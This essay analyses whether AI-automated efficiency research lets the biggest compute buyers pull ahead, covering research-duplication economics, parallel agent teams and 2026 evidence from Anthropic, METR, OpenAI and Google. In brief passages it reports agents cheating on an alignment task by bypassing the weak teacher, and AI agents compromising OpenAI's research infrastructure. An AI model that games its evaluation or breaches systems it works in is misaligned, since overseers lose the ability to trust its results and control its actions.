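Many estimates of r assume that the compute needed for a given result falls threefold a year. In an essay, Epoch AI guesses that the true rate is nearer tenfold, which would make r several times higher. But it adds that if much of that progress came from using a few scale-dependent methods on ever bigger clusters, some of the gains credited to research came from more chips, and r should be lower. Epoch AI leans towards the lower figure.

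A low r would make a runaway lead less likely, but whether rivals can catch up depends on why r is low. If good ideas are running out, the leader slows down and others can catch up. But if research needs more experiments than the available chips can run, the company with the most chips keeps its advantage, and cheap AI researchers do little to help its rivals. The compute objection to an intelligence explosion is therefore quite a good argument that the biggest buyers of compute will stay ahead.

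### Can efficiency make up for a tenfold gap?

Epoch AI considers three ways a developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute might keep up: finding better methods faster than they do, copying their methods, and training on the outputs of their models. Each lets the smaller developer catch up only if it helps that developer more than it helps the leaders.

Finding better methods probably favours the leaders, who run more experiments and employ more of the best-paid researchers. Copying saves the follower some research, but the leaders can copy too. Distillation is the follower's most promising way to catch up, because a leader has no stronger rival model to learn from. Epoch AI guesses that distillation narrows the gap severalfold, but by less than tenfold. If it cut the gap from tenfold to threefold, the smaller company would be about seven months behind instead of 15, at the sixfold yearly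 rate of progress. Epoch AI concludes that efficiency gains probably don't make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute, though it says the evidence is limited and a big breakthrough could change the answer.

DeepSeek's R1 is the case that fits this conclusion least well. Epoch AI estimates that training it took 4 × 10^24 operations, compared with a speculative guess of 4 × 10^25 for OpenAI's o1. If that guess is right, DeepSeek matched o1 with a tenth of the training compute. But OpenAI had invented the approach and had already moved on by the time R1 came out. R1 shows that a tenfold gap need not stop a company from matching a particular model a few months later, but that is much easier than overtaking the company that built it.

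### What could hold the leaders back

A company short of chips has a strong reason to try risky ideas that would save a lot of compute, while a company about to start a very large training run has good reason to stick with what works. DeepSeek's designs, including a form of attention that needs less memory, are the usual example. Scarcity gives the smaller company a real advantage here, but a leader with ten times as many chips can reduce it by testing the risky idea on a tenth of them, which is as many as the smaller company has in total.

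Spillovers also limit how far the leaders can pull away. Researchers move from OpenAI to smaller developers such as Mistral and take what they know with them. They also move in the other direction, and Epoch AI notes that big developers still read the academic literature and can learn from open models. If every advance spread immediately in both directions, a developer ten times ahead of a rival would keep that lead but not extend it, except through methods that save more at larger scale.

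How much the remaining gap matters depends on the work. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* distinguishes measures of performance that have a ceiling, such as the share of a fixed set of tasks that a model gets right, from those that don't, such as the length of task it can complete. By its rough calculation, halving a model's error rate takes about 90 times the compute, so a tenfold compute advantage cuts errors by about 30%. If B's model fails at 10% of tasks, A's fails at 7%. Once better methods have brought B's failures down to 1%, A's are at 0.7%, and few customers with work like sorting invoices will notice the difference. But if a task consists of many steps that all have to go right, A's model can handle tasks about 1.4 times as long as B's, even as methods improve. AI research looks more like this second kind of work, because there is always a longer project to hand over, so the leader's advantage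 may last longest in the work that produces new methods.

The leader's gains might also spread to rivals before they compound. In three of the interviews by Field and colleagues, researchers doubted that developers could keep an advantage secret, because of staff changing jobs, espionage and independent discovery by rivals. This objection is strong at the current pace of progress. If methods improve sixfold a year and B gets A's methods four months late, B's methods are about 1.8 times less efficient than A's, which is a small disadvantage beside the tenfold gap in chips.

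The argument that leaks will let company B keep up becomes weak if progress speeds up. Davidson and Houlden's median guess is that full automation would at first make software progress eight times faster, with a range of 2 to 32. At eight times the speed, four months would bring as much progress as 32 months do now. If efficiency now improves sixfold a year, a four-month lag would then leave B's methods about 120 times less efficient than the leader's. Leaks would have to reach B within about two weeks to help it as much as they do now, and B would still need time to train a model using what it had learned.

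## The case that separate programmes repeat each other's work

If Company B's agents find the same method as Company A's, B keeps up without a leak, but the two companies have paid for one method twice, and B could have used those chips to test something new. On this view, such duplication will be common when several companies use similar agents to look for similar savings, and the field will progress much more slowly than you would expect from its research spending.

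### The research equation

Economists who study growth usually describe research with a short equation. Jones and Williams (1997), in *Measuring the Social Return to R&D*, use this form, apart from a term for new ideas that merely replace old ones:

rate of progress = δ × A^φ × R^λ

Here A is the stock of ideas found so far, and R is the amount of research under way, which for efficiency research means people, agents and the chips that run experiments. The constant δ sets the scale. The exponent φ describes how past discoveries affect the search for new ones. It is positive if past discoveries make new ones easier to find, and negative if researchers find the easiest ideas first.

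The exponent λ, which is above 0 and at most 1, covers the effect of many people working at once. If λ is 1, twice as much research means twice the speed. If λ is 0.5, twice as much research is only 41% faster. (The parameter r, which decides whether automated research accelerates, depends on both exponents.)

Economists call the loss when λ is below 1 "stepping on toes". Jones and Williams (1999), in *Too Much of a Good Thing?*, describe two ways this can happen. Two researchers who don't know about each other may discover the same improvement in inkjet printing, or companies may knowingly race to be first with a more powerful chip. Either way, each company considers only its own expected payoff and ignores how its research makes its rivals' research less productive.

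Jones and Williams found that an economy typically does too little research even when some of it is duplicated, mostly because inventors capture only part of the value of what they invent. The result reversed only when duplication was extremely strong and interest rates were very high. Their model therefore supports dividing research up better among companies, but offers little support for cutting it.

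### One unit of research, four companies

Suppose the field has one unit of research in total. An organisation that does all of it moves at a speed of 1, the pooled speed. If four companies split the research equally, each has a quarter of a unit and moves at a speed of 0.25^λ. The table compares the two arrangements, counting each distinct finding once.

| λ | Each company alone | All four, if findings all differ and everyone shares them at once | All four, if findings are all the same | Share of findings that can be repeats before the split loses to pooling |
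|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 0.44 | 1.74 | 0.44 | 43% |
| 0.8 | 0.33 | 1.32 | 0.33 | 24% |

If all four companies find the same things, they make no more progress than one company would alone. Each company is just as badly off if the findings all differ but nobody shares them.

Overlap can arise even if no company copies another. In Gabrovski (2017), *Simultaneous Innovation and Economic Growth*, firms choose projects from a pool of ideas without coordinating, so some ideas attract several firms and others attract none. If four companies each chose at random among four equally good ideas, they would try about 2.7 different ones on average, and 32% of their work would be repeats. With that much repetition, four separate programmes would make less progress than a pooled one if λ is 0.8, but more if λ is 0.6. With 20 equally good ideas, only 7% of the work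 would be repeats. But companies don't choose at random, and if they all agree on which idea looks best, they all start with that one.

Companies lose more money by leaving ideas untried than by repeating each other's work. In the earlier example, a $50 million programme found a method that saved 5% on a $10 billion cluster. If four companies of that size each find the same method, they spend $200 million in total instead of $50 million. That waste is small compared with the $500 million a year that each of them saves. But if they found four different methods of equal value and shared them, each would save about $1.85 billion a year.

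### Crowding in one company, or overlap across the field

In the first row of the table, splitting up the same amount of research doubles its speed. This odd result holds only if λ describes crowding inside one organisation, where people wait for each other's code or all settle on the same approach. Four small companies would have less of this crowding than one big one.

Forethought uses λ in this sense and applies the equation to a single developer. Its median guess for λ is 0.6, and it gives AI labour and experiment compute equal weight. With those values, 30 times as many AI researchers make progress 2.8 times as fast. If the number of researchers stays the same but each thinks 30 times as fast, progress is 5.5 times as fast, because the work isn't divided among more researchers.

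Jones and Williams, by contrast, use λ for overlap across a whole economy. Each small firm in their model can double its findings by doubling its research, but everyone's research becomes less productive as the total grows. R is then the combined research of all companies, so it is one unit whether one company does all of it or four do a quarter each. If λ is 0.5, a company with a quarter of a unit and no rivals progresses at 0.5. When three equal rivals join it, total progress rises only to 1, so each company now contributes 0.25. Splitting the research can therefore match pooling it only if the companies share everything, and does worse if they don't.

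The two readings need different evidence, and a value of λ estimated for one can't simply be used for the other. But even if all the crowding happens inside organisations, a pooled programme could avoid much of it by splitting into units that work separately and compare results later.

Experiments with AI agents suggest that splitting them into separate teams can produce better results. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, gave agents 12-hour tasks, such as speeding up GPU code, in which a program could score every attempt. On the four tasks where they tried very large teams, the best of ten separate teams of ten agents beat a single team of 100 by 8% to 30%. Agents in a team tended to copy each other's best solutions, which helped a team of ten but made large teams converge on one approach. One company could run all ten teams,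 so this benefit doesn't require rival companies. The evidence on the largest teams is weak, however, with only one to five runs at each size.

Pooling can also do better than separate work if the agents divide the task well. In *AReaL-RSI* (2026), agents that shared results and had specialised roles wrote GPU code with 1.9% to 27.5% lower latency than code from agents exploring independently, and up to 33.9% lower than code from agents that shared results without roles. If both figures are right, sharing alone did worse than independent work in at least one case.

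Giving agents roles doesn't always help, though. When Wang and colleagues put one agent in charge of assigning work and the others could no longer talk to each other, teams did worse than independent agents on all three tasks shown.

OpenAI's researchers coordinated the agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow. According to *Avalon-M1* (2026), the researchers chose which version of the problem each group of agents worked on, moved agents between problems and passed insights from group to group. Rival companies have no shared coordinator, so they can't deliberately avoid repeating each other's experiments unless they reveal what they are working on.

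### Limits to parallel research

For very large numbers of AI researchers, even the equation with λ below 1 may overestimate progress. With any λ above zero, it implies that a company could make progress as fast as it liked by adding enough researchers. Trammell (2026), head of economics at Epoch AI, argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that this is implausible. Trammell gives the example of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, make and test improvements, probably several times over.

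AI research is limited partly by the serial depth of its experiments, meaning that some steps must wait for the results of earlier ones. A company with more chips can run more experiments at once, but it can't finish each one sooner unless the technology improves, for instance through faster chips. It also can't avoid the wait by trying every possible model at once, because a 10-trillion-parameter model would have 2^(10 trillion) possible settings even if each parameter were a single bit.

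Suppose finding a method takes ten two-week experiments, run one after another. One company would find it in 20 weeks. Four companies that each run the same experiments would also take 20 weeks and use four times as many chips.

The other limit is coordination. A million AI researchers are only useful if they can make plans that don't overlap, learn from each other's results and combine their work. Trammell uses "parallelization technology" for whatever makes this possible, such as Anthropic's system for running teams of agents, or a factory simulator that lets engineers test many changes at once. Effective research is then the smaller of what a company can pay for and what its parallelization technology can coordinate. If a company goes from 1,000 agents to 10,000 but can coordinate only 3,000, it progresses as if it had 3,000.

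Trammell distinguishes three cases for what happens once AI does all the research:

- If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as the effective amount of research grows, the usual models still hold.
- If it improves more slowly than that, but faster than the technology the research is meant to advance, progress still explodes, but more slowly.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but progress doesn't keep accelerating.

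An r above 1 is therefore still necessary for an explosion, but no longer sufficient.

Experiments show diminishing returns from adding agents to a team. In *Agensh* (2026), teams of agents spent six hours rebuilding pandoc, a program that converts documents between formats. The version built by one agent passed 33.9% of the tests, compared with 50.9% for 128 agents and 55.1% for 1,024. Each doubling of the team added about 2.4 percentage points up to 128 agents, and about 1.4 points after that. *Avalon-M1* reports that Anthropic also found diminishing returns when it tested teams of up to 100 agents on 24-hour tasks.

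Coordination problems can be severe with weaker models. In the cooperation tests reported in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), doubling the number of agents cut the efficiency of OpenAI's o3 from 44.6% to 18.4%, although total output generally rose for competent models.

These results suggest that a company with ten times as many agents as its rival will make much less than ten times the progress, which weakens the argument that the companies with the biggest clusters will pull far ahead. None of the results shows a hard ceiling, however. Whether the surplus agents would achieve more at another company depends on what causes the limit. A rival with its own coordination tools can put more agents to use if the first company's tools are the cause, but it will repeat the same work if the cause is a sequence of experiments that every company has to go through.

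### Copies of one model

AIs doing research may repeat each other's work more than human researchers do, because so many of them are copies of the same model. Trammell writes that even if every copy of Claude Fable 5 were as smart as Einstein, their biases would be highly correlated, and that "a hundred Einsteins" might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than Einstein and Bohr did together.

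Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that copies of Claude Opus 4.6 working on the same problem all quickly settled on similar ideas unless Anthropic gave each one a different starting point. The task was to find better ways to train a strong model with a much weaker one as its teacher. The score was the share of the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's best possible performance that the training closed. Two human researchers reached 23% in seven days. Nine copies with different, deliberately vague starting points, sharing their findings on a forum, reached 97% in a further five days. Without different starting points, the copies made much less progress, though they still did almost three times as well as the humans.

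Rivals that rent agents from the same supplier could have the same problem. The agents have the same training and can read the same published papers, and the companies renting them all want cheaper training and inference, so the agents may well propose the same experiments in much the same order. If they do, the four-company example comes close to the case where all findings are the same, and a fifth company that rents the same agent adds very little. Several companies would also find the same method within weeks of each other even if nothing leaked, so a short lag between rivals doesn't prove that findings spread. For example, at least three developers had the Chinchilla rule before the public did, but some may have heard about it and others may have worked it out themselves.

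A simple model shows how much correlation matters. Wang and colleagues treat the scores of separate attempts as draws from a normal distribution, so that the expected best of N independent attempts is

μ + σ × a_N

where μ is the average score, σ is the standard deviation, and a_N depends only on the number of attempts. It is zero for one attempt, about 1.03 for four and 1.54 for ten. On one machine-learning task, teams of ten agents scored 79.0 on average, with a standard deviation of 8.5. The best of four independent teams should therefore score about 88. If the scores of any two teams have a correlation of ρ, the gain from picking the best shrinks by a factor of √(1 − ρ). A correlation of 0.75 halves it, so the best of four would score about 83. Four teams that always did exactly the same thing would stay at 79.

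Nobody knows how correlated rival companies' research programmes are. The correlation may be quite low, because companies have different chips, code and data, and in Anthropic's experiment even vague differences in starting point helped a lot. The nine copies could also read each other's posts, so some of their convergence may be due to imitation, which isn't possible between rivals that keep their work secret. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google use agents built on their own models, so their research should be less alike than that of companies sharing a single supplier. Overlap is likely to be worst among companies that rent the same agent, run it on the same kind of chip and give it the same open-source code to improve.

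### The value of checking and of different bets

In the research equation, a repeated finding adds nothing, but repeating work can be valuable if the first result might be wrong. Several results from Anthropic's agents failed in other settings. Their second-best method worked on mathematics but made coding worse, and their best one produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production systems. Some agents also cheated. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it told the strong model to choose that answer and ignored the teacher.

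Suppose half of all promising results are real, and that a second team reproduces 80% of the real ones but only 10% of the false ones. A result that two teams have found then has an 89% chance of being real. This added confidence is useful before a company relies on the result in a large training run. But if both teams use the same agent, they may make the same mistake. If the second team reproduces 60% of the false results, the chance is only 57%. A repeat also confirms nothing for other companies unless they find out about it.

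Separate searches can also get more from the same budget. Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*, gave the same total budget either to one agent or to four that couldn't see each other's work. The four agents' best result was 21% better on average in a programming contest, and their code for a simulated chip needed 14% fewer cycles. But they did no better than the single agent on the task closest to efficiency research, improving a five-minute training run for a small language model.

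Tan and colleagues also found that agents get stuck on their earlier attempts, making smaller and smaller changes as a session goes on. In a test on the contest problem, stuck agents that simply carried on improved by only 1.4% to 1.9%. When the experimenters wiped the agents' memory and kept only the best solution, the agents improved by 4.5% to 9.2%, for slightly more than half the cost. A rival that starts from a published method, without the discoverer's record of failed attempts, might have a similar advantage. But a company can get the same benefit by clearing its own agents' memory, so this doesn't show that the field needs many companies.

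The better reason to want several companies is that they try different ideas. A pooled programme with plenty of chips could have tried DeepSeek's memory-saving form of attention, but its managers might not have thought it worth the effort.

Trammell expects some of these problems to ease. New copies of a model can start with all the information existing copies have, and they can share code and experiment logs without years of training. Switching from human to AI researchers could therefore bring a large one-time increase in how many researchers can usefully work at once. Developers could also make AI teams more varied than human ones, because artificial neural networks are far easier to alter than brains.

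Easier coordination would help each company, but it would also make separate programmes slower relative to a pooled one. If crowding inside organisations disappeared, λ in the four-company example would rise to 1. Four companies whose findings all differed would then progress at the pooled speed, and any overlap would make them slower. More varied agents would reduce the overlap between rivals, but only if suppliers sold different versions to different customers or customers adapted the agents themselves.

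### How to measure duplication

Trammell notes that researchers have barely studied how far AI research can run in parallel, and proposes an experiment. Larger and larger groups of agents would each get the same amount of time to work on the same well-defined problem, such as improving the training efficiency of NanoGPT, a small open-source program for training language models. The results would show how progress grows with the number of agents, at what group size extra agents mostly repeat work or get in each other's way, and how far better coordination tools raise that size. If ten times as many agents made four times as much progress, λ would be about 0.6.

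The study design has to separate progress lost to working in parallel from the effect of the problem getting harder, because a bigger group uses up the easy improvements sooner and spends more of its time on hard ones. One way would be to compare how long groups of different sizes take to reach the same level of efficiency.

To find out how much rival companies repeat each other's work, the experimenters would also need to split a fixed number of agents into groups that have no contact and count how many groups make the same change. They could run this once with the same model in every group and once with a different model in each, to see how much of the overlap comes from sharing a model.

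## Which large buyers are automating this research

How much rival programmes overlap depends first on how many there are. Companies seldom publish what their agents work on, and the figures they do publish mostly describe AI research or coding in general. The share of code that AI writes, for example, includes both fixes to a chat app and changes that speed up a training run, but only the faster training run saves chips. The best evidence of automated efficiency research is a saving a company measured on its own clusters. A test in which agents speed up sample code is weaker evidence, because specialists may already have tuned the company's real code.

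### Anthropic's own figures

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, measures how much of the company's research and development AI carries out, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it divides its computing. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* gives the details. For the first measurement, Anthropic used a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. At AL3 the AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

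Anthropic reviewed internal work records, including Slack messages, and estimated that 26% of its research and development was at AL4 in August, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or AL4, and nothing it measured had reached AL5. Roughly two thirds of the work was at AL3, where a person still directs the AI closely.

About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. The company's monitoring system analysed more than a billion agent decisions in August. If they all came from that platform, each agent made one about every 80 seconds on average. Anthropic did not say how many of the agents were looking for ways to save computing. It reported that 6% of its computing for AI research went to safety work in one sample week in July, but it did not break down the other 94%.

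Anthropic regularly tests its new models on efficiency research by asking each one to make a piece of training code run faster. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and that the unreleased Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Anthropic ran the test itself, and nobody has audited the result. The results are good evidence that the models have become much better at this kind of work, but they don't show a 52-fold saving on Anthropic's clusters.

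The coding figures are less relevant. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that this is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because the figure counts lines of code and ignores their quality.

### METR's study of Anthropic

METR had staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. It published its findings on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The team was equivalent to two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and analysed internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and use of AI. METR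 took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one number. METR found that Anthropic's models have improved on this index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause this. That makes the result more relevant to efficiency research than it first appears. In the formula for capability given earlier, C = k log F + b, a model improves because its developer uses more training operations (F) or has better methods (b). If training compute grew no faster than before, all of the extra speed has to come from b. Let c be the share of the earlier progress that came from more compute, and g the new pace as a multiple of the old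 one. The yearly gain from methods is then

(g − c) / (1 − c)

times what it was. If half of the earlier progress came from compute, a 1.9-fold pace means that the gain from methods rose 2.8-fold. If a third did, it rose about 2.4-fold.

"Methods" here, though, includes better data and extra training on the kinds of task in the tests, neither of which necessarily makes a training run cheaper. Anthropic could also have used more computing for experiments. METR's finding is therefore consistent with a large increase in efficiency research, but doesn't measure one.

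METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Taken literally, this means that without AI, Anthropic would be going about 1.2 times as fast as before. The rest of the speed-up, particularly in late 2025, probably had other causes. The AI mostly assists researchers, though some described "signs of life" suggesting it could soon make important contributions on its own.

### How far to trust the 1.9

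METR's researchers think the true figure is around two but wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3, a wider range than their statistical estimate gives. Other reasonable ways to analyse the same data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny. When METR included models from every developer, the estimate fell to 1.4. One explanation is that Anthropic's older models were better than their scores suggested, which would mean some of the recent rise isn't real. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to the tests than other developers do.

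The test scores have other weaknesses. AECI mostly covers tasks whose answers a program can check, and Anthropic's models now get close to full marks on many of the tests it includes. Anthropic may also have progressed unusually slowly between 2023 and 2025, which would make any later pace look fast. However, METR notes that some growth rates have risen further in recent months, and that AECI has sometimes understated how much more useful a new model was in practice.

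The estimate also depends on models that nobody outside Anthropic can test. Adding recent internal models raised it from about 1.7 to 1.9. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic built three unreleased models, which the report calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and that they finished training between July and October. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), by the blogger thezvi, points out that the released models alone could also fit a single jump with Mythos and no other change of pace.

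Staff gave much higher figures for their own work. In informal Slack polls, those who used the most capable internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice what they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. METR (2026) had already criticised the sample size and framing of a staff survey in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, and noted how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. But a 12-fold gain and a doubled pace can both be true. If AI makes 55% of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the work as a whole goes about twice as fast.

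The largest difficulty is that Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's summary, which thezvi quotes, its staff saw historical data on algorithmic efficiency, on how fully Anthropic uses its chips, and on the efficiency of inference and data. Those figures would show how much computing the research had saved. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat that the company didn't want to publish "a roadmap for others to go faster".

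Readers therefore have to decide how far to trust METR, and some things count in its favour. Donations fund it, and its staff began the study thinking a large acceleration would be surprising, since research usually gets harder and progress depends heavily on computing. METR also disclosed that one team member received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the process, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. It was also willing to contradict Anthropic, its host. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and said the public one "overall understates" the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had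 plausibly crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

Still, Anthropic chose what METR could see. It refused a small number of requests for data, and halfway through the study it dropped a planned check of how it splits its computing between safety and capabilities. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises a company's redactions. The study is much better evidence than a company's own announcement, but it isn't an audit that others could repeat.

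### OpenAI

OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had met its goal of building an automated "research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company used its own measurements to judge that it had met the goal. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

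The figure of 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday in August drew the most attention. In June, the agents' total was still below the humans'. KultureGeek's *OpenAI affirme disposer d'un stagiaire de recherche automatisé* explains that the measure adds up the running time of agents working in parallel. Three agents that each spend eight hours on a problem count as three workdays, whether or not they make progress. The figure therefore shows how quickly use has grown, but it is weak evidence of how much research the agents completed.

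Spending has grown just as quickly. At list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October, four times the mid-August figure, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000. The earlier example of a programme with twenty heavy users cost about $42 million a year at August's level of use and would now cost nearly $140 million. OpenAI doesn't pay list prices, but it does give up the use of the chips for something else.

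OpenAI sorted the agents' research activity into six phases, from choosing a direction to communicating the findings. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that use grew in every phase between January and August, but that high-level planning remained rare, so people still decide which questions justify the computing power.

OpenAI estimates that agents successfully monitor training runs without help 79% of the time, but launch them only 35% of the time. The agents fail 75% of the time on code for inference, but a company may be able to compensate by running several attempts and keeping whichever works, if a program can check the results. Four independent attempts with a 25% chance each would succeed at least once 68% of the time. The real figure would be lower because copies of one model tend to fail in the same way. A change to a serving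 system is also harder to check automatically than a single piece of chip code.

OpenAI also asked researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. If a team's output is proportional to its size, the headcount answer implies that the agents make a team about 1.7 times as productive. If extra people add less than proportionally, as in the research equation with λ at 0.6, the figure drops to about 1.4. These estimates also rest on opinions, but they are far below the 12-fold gain that Anthropic's staff reported and much closer to METR's estimate of the overall pace. Asking people what they would trade probably gives a more realistic answer than asking how productive they feel.

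The number of experiments per active experimenter also reached a record in August. OpenAI says this coincided with wider use of its Codex agents and more available computing, so the increase can't be attributed to the agents alone. OpenAI expects overall progress to grow more slowly than its activity figures.

Automation has also interrupted the research. On 20 July OpenAI shut down a service it used for training, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. Reinforcement-learning training on the newest models it planned to release stopped for two weeks. A company that relies on thousands of agents for its efficiency research risks similar interruptions, and the expected losses should be subtracted from whatever the agents save.

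### Google and Meta

Google's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, is the clearest early case of AI saving its owner computing capacity. It recovered 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing through a change to Borg, the system that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A machine can run out of memory while it still has processor time to spare, or the other way round, and the leftover capacity then can't be used. AlphaEvolve wrote a short formula that scores how well a waiting job fits each machine. Google tested the formula in a simulator and then deployed it across its fleet.

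Google itself measured the saving, but it did so in production over more than a year, which is a much harder test than a benchmark. The fleet does a lot of work besides AI, so the figure doesn't mean that Google's accelerators do 0.7% more work.

A large gain in one piece of code produces a much smaller gain across the whole cluster. Google reported that AlphaEvolve sped up one piece of Gemini's training code by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%. That implies the code took up only about a twentieth of the run. Even if an agent had made it 52 times as fast, as Mythos Preview did with Anthropic's test code, Google would have saved no more than about 5% of the training time. Agents have to find many such improvements to produce a large total gain, which is one reason a company would keep the search running all the time.

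Meta automates kernel writing with KernelEvolve, a system it described in a December 2025 paper. A kernel is a low-level program that carries out one operation on a chip. Meta runs its models on Nvidia and AMD chips and on accelerators of its own design, and each type needs its own version of every kernel. New models and chips arrive constantly, so Meta needs more kernels than its specialists can write. KernelEvolve starts from a specification, writes candidate kernels, runs and times them, and uses the results to decide which ones to develop further. It also looks up documentation about the chip as it works, which matters most for Meta's own accelerators because a model's training data is unlikely to include much code for them.

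KernelEvolve produced correct code for all 250 problems in KernelBench, a public test, and for 160 standard operations on three types of chip. Meta says it cuts the time to develop a kernel from weeks to hours. The company uses it for the models that choose which posts and advertisements people see, rather than for language models. This is still efficiency research on very large clusters, though rivals with other chips and models could make little use of the results.

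### Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceXAI

There is much less evidence for other American buyers. Microsoft's research arm has published R&D-Agent, an open-source system in which one agent proposes ideas and another turns them into code. Its developers tested it mainly on data-science competitions. This shows that Microsoft has people who know how to automate this type of research, but not that the company has done so to save computing in its data centres.

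Amazon designs its own accelerator, Trainium, and outsiders have done some of the automated efficiency research on it. In 2025 a Stanford-led team presented AccelOpt, a group of AI agents that tunes Trainium kernels and keeps notes on what has worked. On a set of test kernels, it raised the average speed from 49% to 61% of the first-generation Trainium chip's theoretical maximum. Faster kernels benefit Amazon by making its chips more attractive to customers, but these results are little evidence of whether Amazon runs a comparable programme itself.

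SpaceXAI trains its own models and would clearly benefit from any method that lets it use fewer chips. There is too little public evidence to tell whether it uses agents to search for such methods, or how much of that work the agents do.

### The Chinese developers

Chinese developers have published some of the most useful efficiency research of recent years, but people designed much of it. In 2025 Alibaba presented Aegaeon, a scheduler that lets many rarely used models share GPUs. In a trial on Alibaba's cloud service, it cut the GPUs needed for a group of models from 1,192 to 213. Moonshot scaled up Muon, a way of adjusting a model's parameters during training, and found in its own experiments that Muon needed only about half as much computing as the usual method. DeepSeek released several of its internal programs for training and serving models, including fast GPU code for its memory-saving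 attention mechanism.

Anyone can use these results, so they affect how fast gains spread. They're poor evidence for or against automation, because they date from before agents could do most of this work, and a company that had an agent suggest the idea or write the code wouldn't necessarily mention it.

ByteDance comes closest to showing an automated programme. In early 2026, researchers from ByteDance and Tsinghua University presented CUDA Agent, a model they trained by trial and error to write code for Nvidia chips, rewarding code that was correct and ran quickly. On KernelBench, a public test, its code usually ran faster than code from PyTorch's automatic compiler. This research result doesn't establish how much of ByteDance's own computing the agent has saved.

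### Companies that rent out their clusters

Some large buyers, such as CoreWeave, mainly rent their clusters to others, and their reasons for doing efficiency research depend on what they sell. If a company charges by the chip-hour and a customer finds a way to train the same model in 10% fewer hours, the customer keeps the whole saving. While chips are scarce, the company can rent the freed hours to someone else, so it neither loses nor gains. If the company instead runs a model and charges for its output, code that needs 10% less chip time lowers its own costs, so it has the same reason as any developer to look for such improvements.

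A cloud company that rents out chips by the hour can still gain by keeping more of them working. CoreWeave told investors in 2025 that its clusters got up to 20% more useful arithmetic out of each chip than typical published training runs. This is a sales claim about how CoreWeave builds and manages its clusters, not about AI agents that look for new methods.

Together AI, which rents out clusters and sells the output of open-weight models, does considerably more efficiency research. Its chief scientist, Tri Dao, led the development of FlashAttention, and the company writes its own fast kernels. A company that rents out clusters can therefore be an important source of this research, though Together AI is much smaller than the biggest buyers.

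Elsewhere, the companies that rent the chips and the companies that make them do much of the efficiency work. Anthropic has written low-level code for the Trainium chips in Amazon's data centres and worked with Amazon's engineers on the chips' design. Nvidia supplies free libraries of fast code, because its chips are worth more when software uses them well. In February 2025 its engineers put DeepSeek's R1 in a loop with a program that checked each new kernel on a GPU and gave the model feedback on what to fix. With about 15 minutes per problem, the loop produced correct code for all the basic problems in KernelBench and 96% of those at the next level of difficulty.

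This division of labour affects how many separate research programmes there are. A gain that Nvidia finds reaches every customer in its next software release, so a hundred companies that rent out chips and rely on Nvidia for this research count as one programme. A company that rents those chips may keep any gains it finds to itself.

### How many programmes there are

The table separates evidence about saving computing from figures on research and coding in general.

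| Buyer | Automated efficiency research | Research or coding in general | Who measured it, and how |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Agents improved scheduling and Gemini's training code | – | Google, in production |
| Meta | Agents write kernels for three types of chip | – | Meta, in production and on a public test |
| Anthropic | Models speed up sample training code | AI "leads" 26% of research; capabilities improve 1.9 times as fast | Anthropic, from work records and its own test; METR, from internal test scores |
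| OpenAI | Agents write some inference and serving code | 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday | OpenAI, from usage logs and estimated success rates |
| ByteDance | A trained agent writes GPU code | – | ByteDance and Tsinghua University, on a public test |
| Microsoft | – | Agents compete in data-science tasks | Microsoft, on a public test |
| Amazon | Outside researchers' agents tune its chips | – | A Stanford-led team, on test kernels |
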